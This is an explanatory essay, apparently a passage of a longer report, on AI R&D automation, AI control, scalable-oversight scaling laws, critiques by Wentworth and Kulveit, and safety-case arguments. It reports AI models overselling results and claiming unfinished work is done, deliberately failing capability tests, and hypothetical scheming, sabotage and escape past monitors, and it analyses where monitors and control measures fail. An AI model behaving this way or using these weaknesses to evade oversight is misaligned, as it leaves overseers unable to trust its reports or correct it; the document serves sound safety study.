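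Research as a whole can speed up much less than the tasks within it. Suppose coding takes half the time on a project and an agent makes it ten times as fast. The project then takes 55 per cent of its original time, so the pace has less than doubled. The remaining work becomes the bottleneck, as code review already has at Anthropic. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but it did not yet believe the research was twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Benjamin Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers in the field noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress by a large amount.

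In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development it has automated. The index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of the work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" by completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anjaly Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* (2026) that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

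At AL4, a person can give Claude a goal and Claude can work out how to achieve it, so "leads" doesn't require Claude to decide what Anthropic should research. AL5 would require a system to identify a problem, decide what work to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Anthropic based its ratings on internal records, including Slack messages, so outsiders can't easily check the ratings.

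OpenAI uses a different milestone, an automated "research intern", and announced in September 2026 that it had reached it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's agents were running for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation, though this figure doesn't measure how much they accomplished.

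OpenAI's agents still need substantial help. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a small part of what the agents wrote. People still set research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

These figures mostly measure how much work agents do, so they are little help in judging whether the work makes AI safer. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) proposed that companies also track whether automation speeds up AI's capabilities more than safety research, and whether people can oversee the faster work. According to figures Anthropic published, as Raj reported, safety work used about 6 per cent of the company's computing power for AI research and development during a week in July 2026. The share was about 12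 per cent for research that AI itself was driving. Anthropic cautioned that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power. Still, Christiano's argument depends on AI speeding up alignment research along with everything else, and a company can choose to direct most of the benefit to capabilities.

### Producing a successor without people

Anthropic uses the term *recursive self-improvement* for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Neither company claims to have a system that can do this. Anthropic has no AL5 work, and people at OpenAI intervene frequently. Both facts suggest that people still do an essential part of the work.

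At Anthropic, the main gap is judgement about which goals to pursue and which results to trust. The company tried to measure this using 129 moments from real research sessions in which a person had taken an unhelpful detour. It asked Claude models what they would do next, and another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each answer with the person's choice. Claude Opus 4.5's answer was rated better than the person's choice 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent.

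These were moments when people had chosen badly, so the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. When Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments when the person had made a strong choice, the models did better than the person only about 20 per cent of the time. Anthropic concluded that the models were improving, and thought that research judgement might be another skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires.

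Even an agent with excellent judgement would need computing power to train a stronger successor. The agents in PostTrainBench had one chip for ten hours, which is enough to adjust a small model but not to create a leading one. A developer can restrict its agent's computing power, so it could still argue that the agent can't produce a stronger successor in a particular setting, though that argument depends partly on containment.

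The evidence from 2026 therefore supports part of the concession that useful systems can build optimizers. Agents can train models with existing tools, and they can outperform experts on some narrow tasks where success is easy to measure. No public evidence shows that an agent can produce a stronger successor without people. But if an agent's work includes training models, a developer who relies on its weakness for safety can no longer claim that it is unable to train one, and has to consider what those models might do.

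The evidence doesn't settle the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Agents have helped with research before doubling its pace, as Christiano expected, and at least some of that research was about safety. Nobody has used them for anything like a pivotal act. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and argues that such a system could also work on alignment. But it admits that it doesn't know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and can't assume safety research will keep pace.

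Anthropic monitors its research agents instead of relying on them being weak. In August 2026, about 30,000 of them were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before an agent could carry it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 went to people. The low block rate is encouraging if the monitor catches most harmful actions, but the rate doesn't measure how many it missed.

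## The AI control proposal and its critics

Anthropic's monitoring of its research agents resembles AI control, the use of safety measures that should work even if a model is misaligned. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued for AI control in 2023 and 2024, and set out the strategy in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024). They argued that companies should control every model that might be scheming, and that companies could do this for the first very useful AI systems without a research breakthrough. In their first experiment, on simple programming tasks, control measures made an untrusted model much safer to use while reducing its usefulness only slightly.

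### The claim and its scope

Greenblatt and Shlegeris describe two lines of defence against a scheming model. Alignment means making sure the model isn't scheming, and control means making sure it would fail if it were. Scheming can then cause a catastrophe only if both defences fail. They thought control deserved at least about as much investment as alignment, partly because a company can check control more easily.

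Proponents of AI control compare it to how careful companies protect themselves against their own staff. A bank, for example, can't be sure that none of its employees has taken a bribe, so it organises the work to limit how much a few dishonest employees can steal.

The claim covers only a limited range of systems. Greenblatt and Shlegeris call a system *transformatively useful* if it could substantially reduce the risk from later AI systems, most likely by speeding up research and some other work greatly, perhaps 30-fold. They expected such a system to be very dangerous if nobody restrained it, because its skill at planning, writing software and understanding its own situation would also help it escape and gain power. In August 2026, Anthropic did not believe that AI had doubled the pace of its research, so its systems were well short of this standard.

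The argument depends on transformatively useful systems arriving before systems that no company could feasibly control. Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought control would probably fail against a system so far beyond people at hacking, persuasion or manipulating scientific results that a team of experts couldn't understand or match what it did, even given months. They didn't think early useful systems would need such skills, but a system might still acquire them by accident. They considered this a serious concern, though unlikely as long as companies didn't train their models much harder on those skills than on the work they wanted done.

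They found it harder to explain why control would work even against systems without such skills. Their optimism came mostly from thinking through many cases, and they admitted they couldn't justify it briefly.

### Control as a claim about what a model can't do

To test its control measures, a company appoints a *red team* to play the attacker. The red team looks for the most harmful thing the model could achieve in the setting where the company plans to use it. The test does not depend on the model's goals. *ControlConf 2026* (2026), a conference summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this as the most valuable feature of the approach, because experiments can establish what a model can do more easily than whether it is aligned.

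A claim of control is therefore a kind of inability claim. The claim about the software company's newer model is that it can't do serious harm within the restrictions around it, while the claim about the older model covers any realistic setting. Greenblatt and Shlegeris similarly describe an ordinary test for dangerous capabilities as the special case of a control test in which the developer has no safeguards.

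A control test supports a claim about real use only if the test resembles real use closely enough. According to *Near and medium term AI control safety cases*, the test setting must be no harder for the model to attack than the real one, and the red team must be able to find any attack the model could find. Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought a red team could do this for early systems, because the team can fail and try again, while a model that fails once may give itself away.

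Even so, they thought that if the tests put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model at under 1 per cent, the true figure would probably be more like 5 to 20 per cent, because the tests themselves might be flawed. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case*, which followed a detailed paper with Shlegeris and the UK AI Security Institute, lists as its first lesson that control tests are far more complicated than expected.

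The company also needs to monitor the model. People can do some of this, but they are slow and expensive, so the proposal gives much of the work to models that the company trusts because they seem too weak to scheme. Greenblatt and Shlegeris described GPT-4 not scheming as a central assumption. They would have been much more pessimistic about control if every model smarter than GPT-3, its predecessor, had been secretly cooperating against people.

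A company that uses control still relies on a weak AI, but to check the work rather than do it. The problems of measuring an AI's weakness now apply to this overseer.

### As the gap between overseer and overseen grows

A trusted model can improve only as long as its developer can rule out scheming. Untrusted models don't have this limit, so the capability gap between the two will grow unless researchers find another way to establish trust. Greenblatt and Shlegeris accept that control would fail if the gap became too large. Overseers would no longer understand what they were checking, and red teams could no longer work out what the model might do.

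Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly this happens. Scalable oversight means using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. The researchers had language models play four games in which one side acts as the overseer and the other tries to defeat it. They scored the models with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If a player's rating is D points below its opponent's, its expected chance of winning is

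1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven, or about 9 per cent. Each model had a general rating, based on people's votes between chatbots' answers, and separate ratings for how well it played each side of each game. From the relation between these ratings, Engels and colleagues projected how often oversight would succeed against a model whose general rating was 400 points above the overseer's:

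| Game | Projected success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate: judging which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia: finding a hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Code review: spotting a deliberately hidden flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargame: stopping an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate's rate of 51.7 per cent is much higher than the others but barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time. The projected rates generally fall as the overseen system becomes stronger.

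The games differed in which side gained more from general ability. In the main debate experiment, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did not. In code review, extra ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. This is discouraging for AI companies, because much of the work they give AI agents is coding.

The results suggest that oversight gets harder as the gap in ability grows, and that the type of task matters a great deal. They are not estimates of how often a real company's control measures would fail. The games were simple, the models were playing assigned roles, and the projections assume that greater ability will keep improving performance at the same rate. A company can also make up for weak oversight in other ways, such as not using its strongest model for work that is hard to check.

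Engels and colleagues also studied crossing a large capability gap in smaller steps, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. This helped in some games, but every step has to succeed. It also goes further than the control proposal because it relies on the overseen model as the next overseer, and good behavior under restrictions doesn't show that a model can be trusted to oversee others.

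They also gave a formula for how risk builds up if a developer has to oversee new systems repeatedly and a single failure is permanent. With a 10 per cent chance of failure each time, the chance of keeping control falls below half after seven rounds, since 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. With a 1 per cent chance, it takes 69 rounds. Control that is quite reliable each time can therefore still be a poor permanent arrangement.

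Some signs are more hopeful. Greenblatt has since told Transformer, for its article *No, alignment isn't solved*, that basic methods of scalable oversight have worked better than he expected, although researchers have put less effort into them than he hoped. This is an expert's impression, and he gave no success rate. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026), an opinion paper, suggests that instead of judging every change to a program, people could approve the much shorter list of decisions that the changes must respect. This would save a lot of reading, but the company would need a reliable automatic way to check whether each change respects those decisions.

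Chan and colleagues use the term *oversight gap* for the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The gap can be large even when capable overseers are available, because a company may decide that using them takes too much time or money.

### Wentworth's objection: most of the risk comes later

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that control would not help much even if it worked. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he distinguishes early transformative AI, which is roughly as capable as people, from the superintelligence that follows. He thinks scheming by early systems accounts for a fairly small part of the total danger, and superintelligence for far more. In his view, early systems matter mainly because people hope to use them to work out how to align the later ones.

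Wentworth expects this hope to fail because of what he calls slop, meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. In his scenario, a company asks its AI how to align a superintelligence, and the AI produces a plausible answer. Nobody can test the answer by building a superintelligence, because a failed test could kill everyone. The researchers persuade themselves that the problem is solved, and the company goes ahead.

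This can happen without any model scheming. Even if a tool correctly shows that the company's AI isn't scheming, the AI can still be wrong. Asking it to criticise its own proposal might only produce arguments that the researchers find convincing. Wentworth's objection is similar to Yudkowsky's doubt about whether people could check an AI's contributions to alignment research.

Some of the best evidence for the slop worry comes from Greenblatt himself. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he reports that the AI models he works with often oversell their results, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't. This happens mostly on large or difficult tasks that are hard to check. A second copy of the AI can review the work, but a misleading write-up sometimes convinces it too. He suspects that training has rewarded the models for appearing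 to succeed, and doesn't think they are scheming.

Greenblatt based this mainly on his own experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which he often pushed to the limit of their abilities. He thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that the behaviour would be much less of a problem within a year on tasks like his. But he thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about what good work looks like. Much of the research on aligning superintelligence is probably like this.

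Shlegeris replied that Wentworth's post was a reasonable account of control's limitations, but he was not persuaded that control should get less than about 20 per cent of the effort spent on safety research. He thought it was clearly good to stop early systems from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale, though he had not worked out in detail how much this would reduce the overall risk. He also wanted control research to find ways of getting useful work from models that are scheming. He did not count getting good research from models that aren't scheming as a control problem, so the proposal does not cover slop from a well-meaning model.

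Scheming by early systems could also make later ones dangerous. *ControlConf 2026* describes a scenario in which an AI that is better than any human programmer sabotages the alignment of its successor. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued at the conference that early models can't take over the world directly but have a great deal of leverage through the data centres they run in. If so, some of the danger that Wentworth attributes to superintelligence would start with a failure that control is meant to prevent.

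One reader of Wentworth's post used invented numbers to compare control research with alignment research. In the example, early systems carry a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and superintelligence a 99 per cent risk, so the chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.9 per cent. If a billion dollars spent on control halves the early risk, survival rises to 0.95 per cent. If a billion dollars spent on alignment cuts the later risk to 98 per cent, survival rises to 1.8 per cent. The reader concluded that both were worth funding, although in this example the money spent on alignment adds 18 times as much to the chance of survival.

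The calculation treats the two risks as unrelated, although the main reason for wanting early systems is that their safety research could reduce the later risk. If control also let people get enough good research from those systems to cut the later risk to 98 per cent, the chance of survival would rise to 0.95 × 0.02, or 1.9 per cent. On these numbers, the value of control depends much more on whether people can get good safety research from the controlled systems than on the size of the early risk.

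About eight months after his post, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their main disagreement but had not debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early systems to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with other problems, while Shlegeris expects the opposite. Greenblatt's report doesn't settle this, because it concerns models that neither of them would call transformative.

### How much time control could buy

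Greenblatt and Shlegeris never claimed that control would work on a superintelligence far more capable than people. They hoped that companies would use controlled systems to solve the most urgent safety problems, and would put off building anything uncontrollable in the meantime. In their 2024 essay, they argued that much stronger AI might not save a company much time. If setting up control measures takes three months and the research a company needs would take its people 30 years, an AI that makes research 30 times as fast would finish it in one year, for a total of 15 months. An AI that makes research 3,000 times as fast would finish it in under four days, but setup would still take three months.

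Saving one year is a small benefit compared with the extra danger, unless someone else is about to build the more dangerous system. Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought that if companies developed AI as fast as possible, the time between the first transformatively useful system and the first uncontrollable one could well be as short as six months or a year. That would be too short for their own 15-month example. They hoped the leading companies would be one to three years ahead of everyone else and would use this lead to slow down.

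Several speakers at the 2026 control conference used a similarly short timeline, in which AI automates coding by mid-2028 and superintelligence arrives by mid-2029. This was a 25th-percentile estimate, so the forecasters thought events would probably move more slowly.

Some of Wentworth's readers doubted that control could gain any time without an agreement to pause, because companies could use the work of early systems to build superintelligence sooner as well as to make it safe. Safety research would then go faster but still not catch up with capabilities research. Greenblatt made a related point on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that AI is especially good at AI research and development because companies are trying hard to make it so and because results in that field are fairly easy to verify. In his 2026 post, he expected that the tendency to oversell would hurt safety research more than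 capabilities research, and that the difference would grow.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt answer that control was never a complete plan. In their essay, they also urge companies to hold off on AI that could easily destroy humanity while weaker systems can still solve the critical problems. But control measures can't make a company wait. One hypothesis at the conference was that safety depends less on the available techniques than on whether companies will give up some capability in order to use them.

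### The lost-warnings objection

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, worries that control could increase the danger from AI. In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), which he describes as mostly a guess, he suggests that control makes little difference if alignment is going well. If alignment is failing, control may prevent the medium-sized accidents that would have frightened people into acting, but not be strong enough to stop a catastrophe.

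His argument relies on society's existing defences. Overthrowing a government is difficult, so a fairly weak AI that tried to seize power would probably fail even if its developer had no control measures, and the failure would be public. He points out that governments regulated aviation safety only after people had died, even where experts already knew about the problems. If a company stops the AI internally, he expects the company to publish a vague statement that its safety systems worked.

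Kulveit compared control to a dam that holds back the floods that come every one to ten years but may burst in a fifty-year flood. People feel safe and build houses near the river, so the large flood does more damage than it would have without the dam. He added that he was not asking anyone to cause accidents deliberately. One reader answered that the post still seemed to advise against preventing them. The reader argued that there are already houses by the river, and that Kulveit would leave them unprotected because of what other people might build later. Kulveit's post makes an exception for containment based on formal methods or theory, which he thought was more likely to work on stronger systems.

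A defender of control who discussed the post with Kulveit agreed that the concern was real but doubted that it made control harmful overall. The defender argued that companies that look for misbehaviour are more likely to find evidence of it. Many of the most dangerous things an AI could do, such as sabotaging safety research, would cause no visible accident, so if the company didn't catch them, nobody would. The defender also thought that an AI was unlikely to escape and kill people before it had a plausible chance of taking over, and by then a warning would be too late.

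This reply fits the original proposal, in which catching a model scheming counts as a success. Greenblatt and Shlegeris expected that a company that caught its model scheming would be far more willing to shut it down until someone found a credible solution.

Kulveit expects a smooth range of accidents, from trivial to catastrophic, and thinks control would remove the small and medium ones. His example of a useful small accident is Sydney, the persona of an early Microsoft chatbot, which unsettled people outside the AI companies. The defender didn't think Sydney had done much to motivate society to respond. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, casts further doubt on the value of such warnings. Its page *Will there be warning shots?* argues that any warning would almost certainly come from a much weaker AI, and that people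 might draw the wrong lesson from it. After a terrorist attack with an AI-designed disease, for instance, AI companies might demand permission to build stronger AI as a defence.

If public accidents teach people little, control prevents fewer useful warnings than Kulveit fears. But he also expected that companies would not shut down a new model after catching it sabotaging their work, and that objection remains. Catching a model privately can replace a public warning only if the company acts on what it has found or publishes enough detail for others to act.

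## Inability and control arguments in the 2024 safety-case framework

A company has to decide whether its AI control measures are good enough or, if it relies on a weak model instead, whether that model is weak enough. It may also have to convince a regulator. *Safety Cases*, a March 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and three co-authors, sets out how a developer could argue for either kind of claim. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute later based several example safety cases on this framework.

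In the framework, a developer has to show that its AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe during a set period of use. A catastrophe might mean billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and an acceptable chance might be below 0.1 per cent. The limit should be lower for worse outcomes. When the period ends, the developer has to justify the system again.

### From a catastrophe to claims about a model

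Nobody can safely test whether an AI will cause a catastrophe, so the framework breaks the question into smaller claims. Suppose the software company wants to put 500 copies of its newer model to work on its code. It would go through six steps:

1. Describe everything it wants to put into use, including the models, the monitoring software and the staff who review the work, and say where the system will operate.
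2. List specific outcomes that must not happen, such as a copy of the model leaving the company's servers.
3. Justify any assumptions that don't depend on how the AI behaves, such as the assumption that outsiders can't steal the model. Independent auditors might test this one by trying to break in.
4. Divide the whole into small subsystems, such as a single copy of the model together with the program that monitors it.
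5. Argue that no subsystem is likely to cause any of the listed outcomes by itself.
6. Argue that the subsystems are unlikely to cause them together.

The company needs separate evidence for step 6. If one of 500 copies misbehaves and a reviewer notices, the company can shut down the others, but it has no such chance if all 500 act at once. Several copies together might also have knowledge that none of them has alone. *Safety Cases* suggests measuring how much a group's work improves as the group grows from 10 copies to 100 and then 1,000. For a company like Anthropic, with tens of thousands of research agents, testing one agent would provide only part of the evidence it needs.

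### The four kinds of argument

A developer can support steps 5 and 6 with four kinds of argument, including inability and control arguments. An *inability argument* is the claim that a system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, as an infant could not steal a diamond. A *control argument* is the claim that the measures around a capable system would prevent the harm, as jail prevents a robber from stealing the diamond.

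In a *trustworthiness argument*, the developer claims that a system could cause the harm but won't. Good behaviour in tests doesn't establish this, because the system may meet rare inputs that the testers never tried, or it may be scheming. If the developer rules out scheming by showing that the system can't do the reasoning that scheming requires, the trustworthiness argument also depends on the system's weakness.

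A *deference argument* relies on the judgement of an AI adviser. In the analogy, the diamond's owner hires a security firm and believes the manager's assurance that the diamond is safe. The adviser must judge safety at least as reliably as the people who would otherwise decide, and the developer needs good reason to trust it before relying on it.

*Safety Cases* rates these arguments on three scales. Practicality is how soon a developer could make the argument. Maximum strength is how much confidence the argument could provide at best, and a strong one could bring the risk down to an acceptable level on its own. Scalability is how capable a system the argument could cover. An argument with weak scalability doesn't extend to AI that could automate half of all cognitive work, by economic value, in a large economy. One with strong scalability extends to AI whose work people can't reliably check.

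| Argument | Practicality | Maximum strength | Scalability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Moderate to strong | Strong | Weak |
| Control | Moderate to strong | Strong | Moderate to strong |
| Trustworthiness, by ruling out scheming | Varies | Moderate | Moderate |
| Deference to a truthful AI | Moderate | Varies | Strong |

Inability arguments become harder to make as AI becomes more capable, because an AI that could do half of a country's cognitive work would probably also have some dangerous abilities. For example, it could probably earn enough money online to keep itself running and make more copies of itself.

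Control looks better in the table than in the ratings for particular methods. Isolation scales poorly because most work involves contact with the outside world. Monitoring rates only weak to moderate because people can't easily check work that is beyond their abilities. Two control methods do rate strong for scalability, but both have other problems. Reading a model's plans from its internal computations would require better tools than researchers had in 2024. Removing dangerous knowledge from a model doesn't block routes to harm that need no special knowledge, such as persuading an employee to help.

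Clymer and colleagues expected that as AI became more powerful, developers would rely mostly on arguments about inability at first, then control, then trustworthiness, and eventually deference.

### What inability and control have to prove

Inability and control are both claims about what a system can't do, but they place different burdens on the developer:

| | Inability | Control |
|---|---|---|
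| What the developer must prove | The system can't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even without restrictions | The system can't cause the harm while specific measures are in place |
| What evidence counts | Failure on tests that draw out its full ability, with a margin for later improvements | A complete list of routes to harm, and failed attacks along them by a capable adversary |
| What would refute it | Success on the test tasks, or signs that the tests missed an ability | A successful attack, a route missing from the list, or theft of the model |
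| When it expires | When further training or better tools could use up the margin | When the model, its access, its users or the measures change |

For an inability argument, a red team works out how the system, or a person using it, might cause each kind of harm if the system were unrestricted. Testing most of these scenarios directly would be dangerous, so the team designs safer tasks that the system would have to be able to do before it could cause the harm. For instance, a system that could support itself on the internet should be able to open its own account on a website that pays for small jobs. Researchers have since developed a detailed argument of this kind for cyberattacks.

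A model may fail a task it could do with a little practice, or fail on purpose. Testers therefore train it on human demonstrations of the task and test it again. *Safety Cases* called this the best available method in 2024, but listed ways it could go wrong. The model might be able to do the task by an approach the demonstrations don't show. There might be too few examples, or the training itself might fail. A sufficiently advanced model might resist the training. Researchers did not yet understand well when the method was reliable.

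The model also has to remain incapable of the dangerous task after its release, when users may connect it to better software tools and it may learn from its conversations. The developer allows for this with a margin of safety, which it can measure by testing the model on easier versions of the task. A model that can't find an obvious flaw in a ten-line program is a long way from being able to break into a bank, but one that can do everything except the last step may succeed with tools released a month later. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, it can test the model again and withdraw it if necessary. It can't withdraw a model it has published, so the margin for that model has to cover every later improvement.

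For a control argument, the red team runs similar tests with the restrictions in place. The developer must first show that nobody can steal the model, because a thief could run it without the restrictions. The developer then decides which parts of the system to treat as hostile. The software company would assume that the newer model, and perhaps some of its users, are working against the company, and that the older model monitoring them is reliable. It has to justify trusting the older model, so its control argument includes a trustworthiness argument about that model.

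Nobody can prove that a list of routes to harm is complete, so the developer argues that its red team is about as good at finding routes as the model and its users are. The red team has some advantages, such as knowing how the safeguards work and having AI to help, but these may not be enough against a system that can devise plans no person would think of.

The developer also has to allow for repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success and a 38 per cent chance that a reviewer catches it, and otherwise fails without anyone noticing. If the company shuts the system down the first time it catches an attempt, the chance that the system succeeds before then is

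P(success) / (P(success) + P(caught)) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.38) = 0.05.

If the company carries on regardless, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. The safeguards are the same in both cases, so a control argument must cover what the company will do after a warning. The calculation also treats the attempts as independent, although a system might learn from a failure that nobody noticed. *Safety Cases* therefore suggests giving the system some practice attempts before measuring how often it succeeds.

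### Combining the layers

A developer can combine these arguments because harm requires ability, an attempt and failed safeguards. To see how this works, take some invented numbers. The newer model has failed every test for a serious attack, but there is a 0.2 chance that the tests missed the ability. There is a 0.1 chance that the model would attempt an attack, and a 0.05 chance that it would then succeed before anyone caught it. Multiplying these gives

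0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001.

That is 0.1 per cent, the example limit in *Safety Cases*, although none of the three layers comes close to that limit alone.

But a developer can multiply the numbers like this only if each one takes the earlier ones into account. Written out in full, the calculation is

P(harm) = P(able) × P(attempt, if able) × P(safeguards fail, if able and attempting).

The figure of 0.05 may not meet this condition. The company probably got it from a red team that worked with the abilities it had seen in the model. If the model has an ability that the tests missed, the red team was a weaker attacker than the model would be. Suppose the safeguards would fail half the time against the hidden ability. The risk is then

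0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01,

which is ten times as high. The chance of an attempt may also be too low. The tests might have missed the ability because they were poor, but the model might also have failed them deliberately, and a model that does so is more likely to be scheming. If the chance of an attempt is also 0.5, the risk rises to 0.05, or 50 times the original figure.

The layers depend on one another partly because they share evidence. Inability and control arguments both use test tasks, and both rely on training to bring out the model's full ability. If it doesn't, both arguments will look stronger than they are.

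Safeguards can also share weaknesses, so that one fault disables several at once. For example, two monitoring models trained on similar data may miss the same attack. Clymer and colleagues recommend training monitors on different data and checking that they make different mistakes. They also recommend expanding a system's use gradually, so that the developer can see unrelated failures becoming more common before several happen together. Related failures might come without this warning.

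A stricter approach, in keeping with AI control, is to assume that the model is able and willing to cause harm. The first two numbers then become 1, and the safeguards have to meet the limit alone. In the example, they could fail at most 1 time in 1,000 against the model's full ability, instead of 1 in 20. This is much harder to show, so a company may prefer a mixed argument, as Anthropic does in its risk reports. The company then has to estimate how well each layer would work if the others had already failed.

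### What safety engineers ask for

Clymer and his co-authors borrowed the safety case from older industries, and some researchers in those fields think they left out too much. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that work on AI safety cases cites the method's record in industries such as nuclear power but departs from how those industries use it.

In those industries, engineers start a safety case when they start developing a system and keep it up to date until the system goes out of use. They identify hazards, remove those they can, and make the rest less likely or less harmful. Someone then takes responsibility for accepting the remaining risk. Under UK regulation, this risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the responsible person must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

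Feakins and colleagues compare AI with aerospace. Engineers test how well an aircraft withstands bird strikes, but the aircraft is safe because of decisions they made throughout its development. A developer that tests a finished model, finds nothing dangerous and declares it safe has done only part of this work.

The criticism applies especially to inability arguments. The software company might say that its older model failed every dangerous test. A safety engineer would also ask what data the model learned from, and whether anyone had tried to keep dangerous material out of it. The answers don't depend on the tests, so they would still count if the tests turned out to be flawed. The engineering standard would also be more demanding for control arguments. Even after reducing the risk to 0.1 per cent, the company would have to add another monitor if it was cheap and effective.

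*Safety Cases* focuses on deployment and mentions only briefly that developers could adapt the framework to decisions about training. It says more about what happens after release, recommending that auditors keep checking a safety case and withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it. It also recommends that an independent team write a "risk case" explaining why the system might be dangerous, so that a regulator can weigh the two like arguments in a trial. The idea comes from the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who reviewed the 2006 loss of a British military aircraft in Afghanistan. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not add to them, and that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence rejected them. But a regulator that rejects risk cases as a replacement could still find them useful as a check on safety cases.

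The engineering approach is also hard to apply to the worst outcomes. Engineers usually combine a hazard's probability with its severity, and the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite, so even a tiny probability looks unacceptable. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the "reasonably practicable" principle helps here. However, if the harm is infinite, no expense or effort to reduce the risk is disproportionate, so someone still has to decide how much risk to tolerate.

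In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful that the older methods will work without major changes. They reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments. Traditional engineers build a system to a specification, and in aviation they freeze the software once a regulator has certified it. AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and then keep changing it. A company that uses another developer's model may not know when the model has changed, so the company's safety case could become invalid without anyone noticing.

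Lee and colleagues recommend stating the conditions of each claim, including the setting, the controls and the assumptions about the model's abilities. They divide claims into assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based types, which can overlap. A control argument seems to need the last two to overlap, because it concerns what a model can do under certain constraints. The software company would then name in its claim the version of the model, the systems it can reach and the checks on its work, and a change to any of these would prompt a review.

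### An inability argument that depended on oversight

Stating the conditions can reveal that an inability argument is actually a different kind of argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) includes an example from a study of how well decision-makers understand the safety cases they approve. Over 12 weeks, a team of four played the roles of safety experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wanted a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write software for the robots.

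The team hoped to reuse a safety case that Google DeepMind had published in 2025. According to that safety case, the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming because it lacked two necessary abilities: situational awareness, or understanding its own circumstances, and stealth, or getting past oversight as well as a highly skilled person could. But a model needs stealth only if someone is watching it, so the stealth part of the argument depended on the people and systems overseeing the model inside Google.

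Barrett and colleagues concluded that this was arguably a control argument. A customer gets the model but not the developer's oversight, so the claim doesn't apply to the customer's use. The two companies also needed protection against different amounts of harm. Barrett's team took "severe harm" in the original case to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million and the risk of injury very low.

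The team therefore limited the agent to RobotCorp's product developers, worked out how its code could cause harm, and added controls. RobotCorp would monitor the code, design the robots to cope with harmful code, and prepare to take affected systems out of use. The new claim covered only three months, and any new version of the model would need checks before it could add code to the products.

The team recorded 18 objections to the revised safety case. Eleven concerned the inability argument, which the team had kept as supporting evidence but planned to remove. One of these was that the claims about stealth and situational awareness relied on the same testing method, so a flaw in it could undermine both. The control argument had a similar problem, because it assumed that its main protections had no weakness in common. The agent might also act faster than people could respond.

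The list of routes to harm was also incomplete. When the team compared it with a report on insider risk from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, they found they had overlooked that the agent might influence RobotCorp's employees or give an outsider access to the company's systems.

Since this was a role-playing exercise, the team had no evidence that the new controls would work. The exercise was also not an independent test of Google DeepMind's argument, because one of the researchers had already led a critical review of that argument. Still, it changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for developing the controls and gathering evidence about them.

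Barrett and colleagues think inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable models. Each customer would then have to make its own control argument. They want AI developers to help by publishing the conditions under which their safety claims hold, as suppliers of safety-critical parts for cars and railways already do.

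## The cyber inability argument, 2024 to 2026

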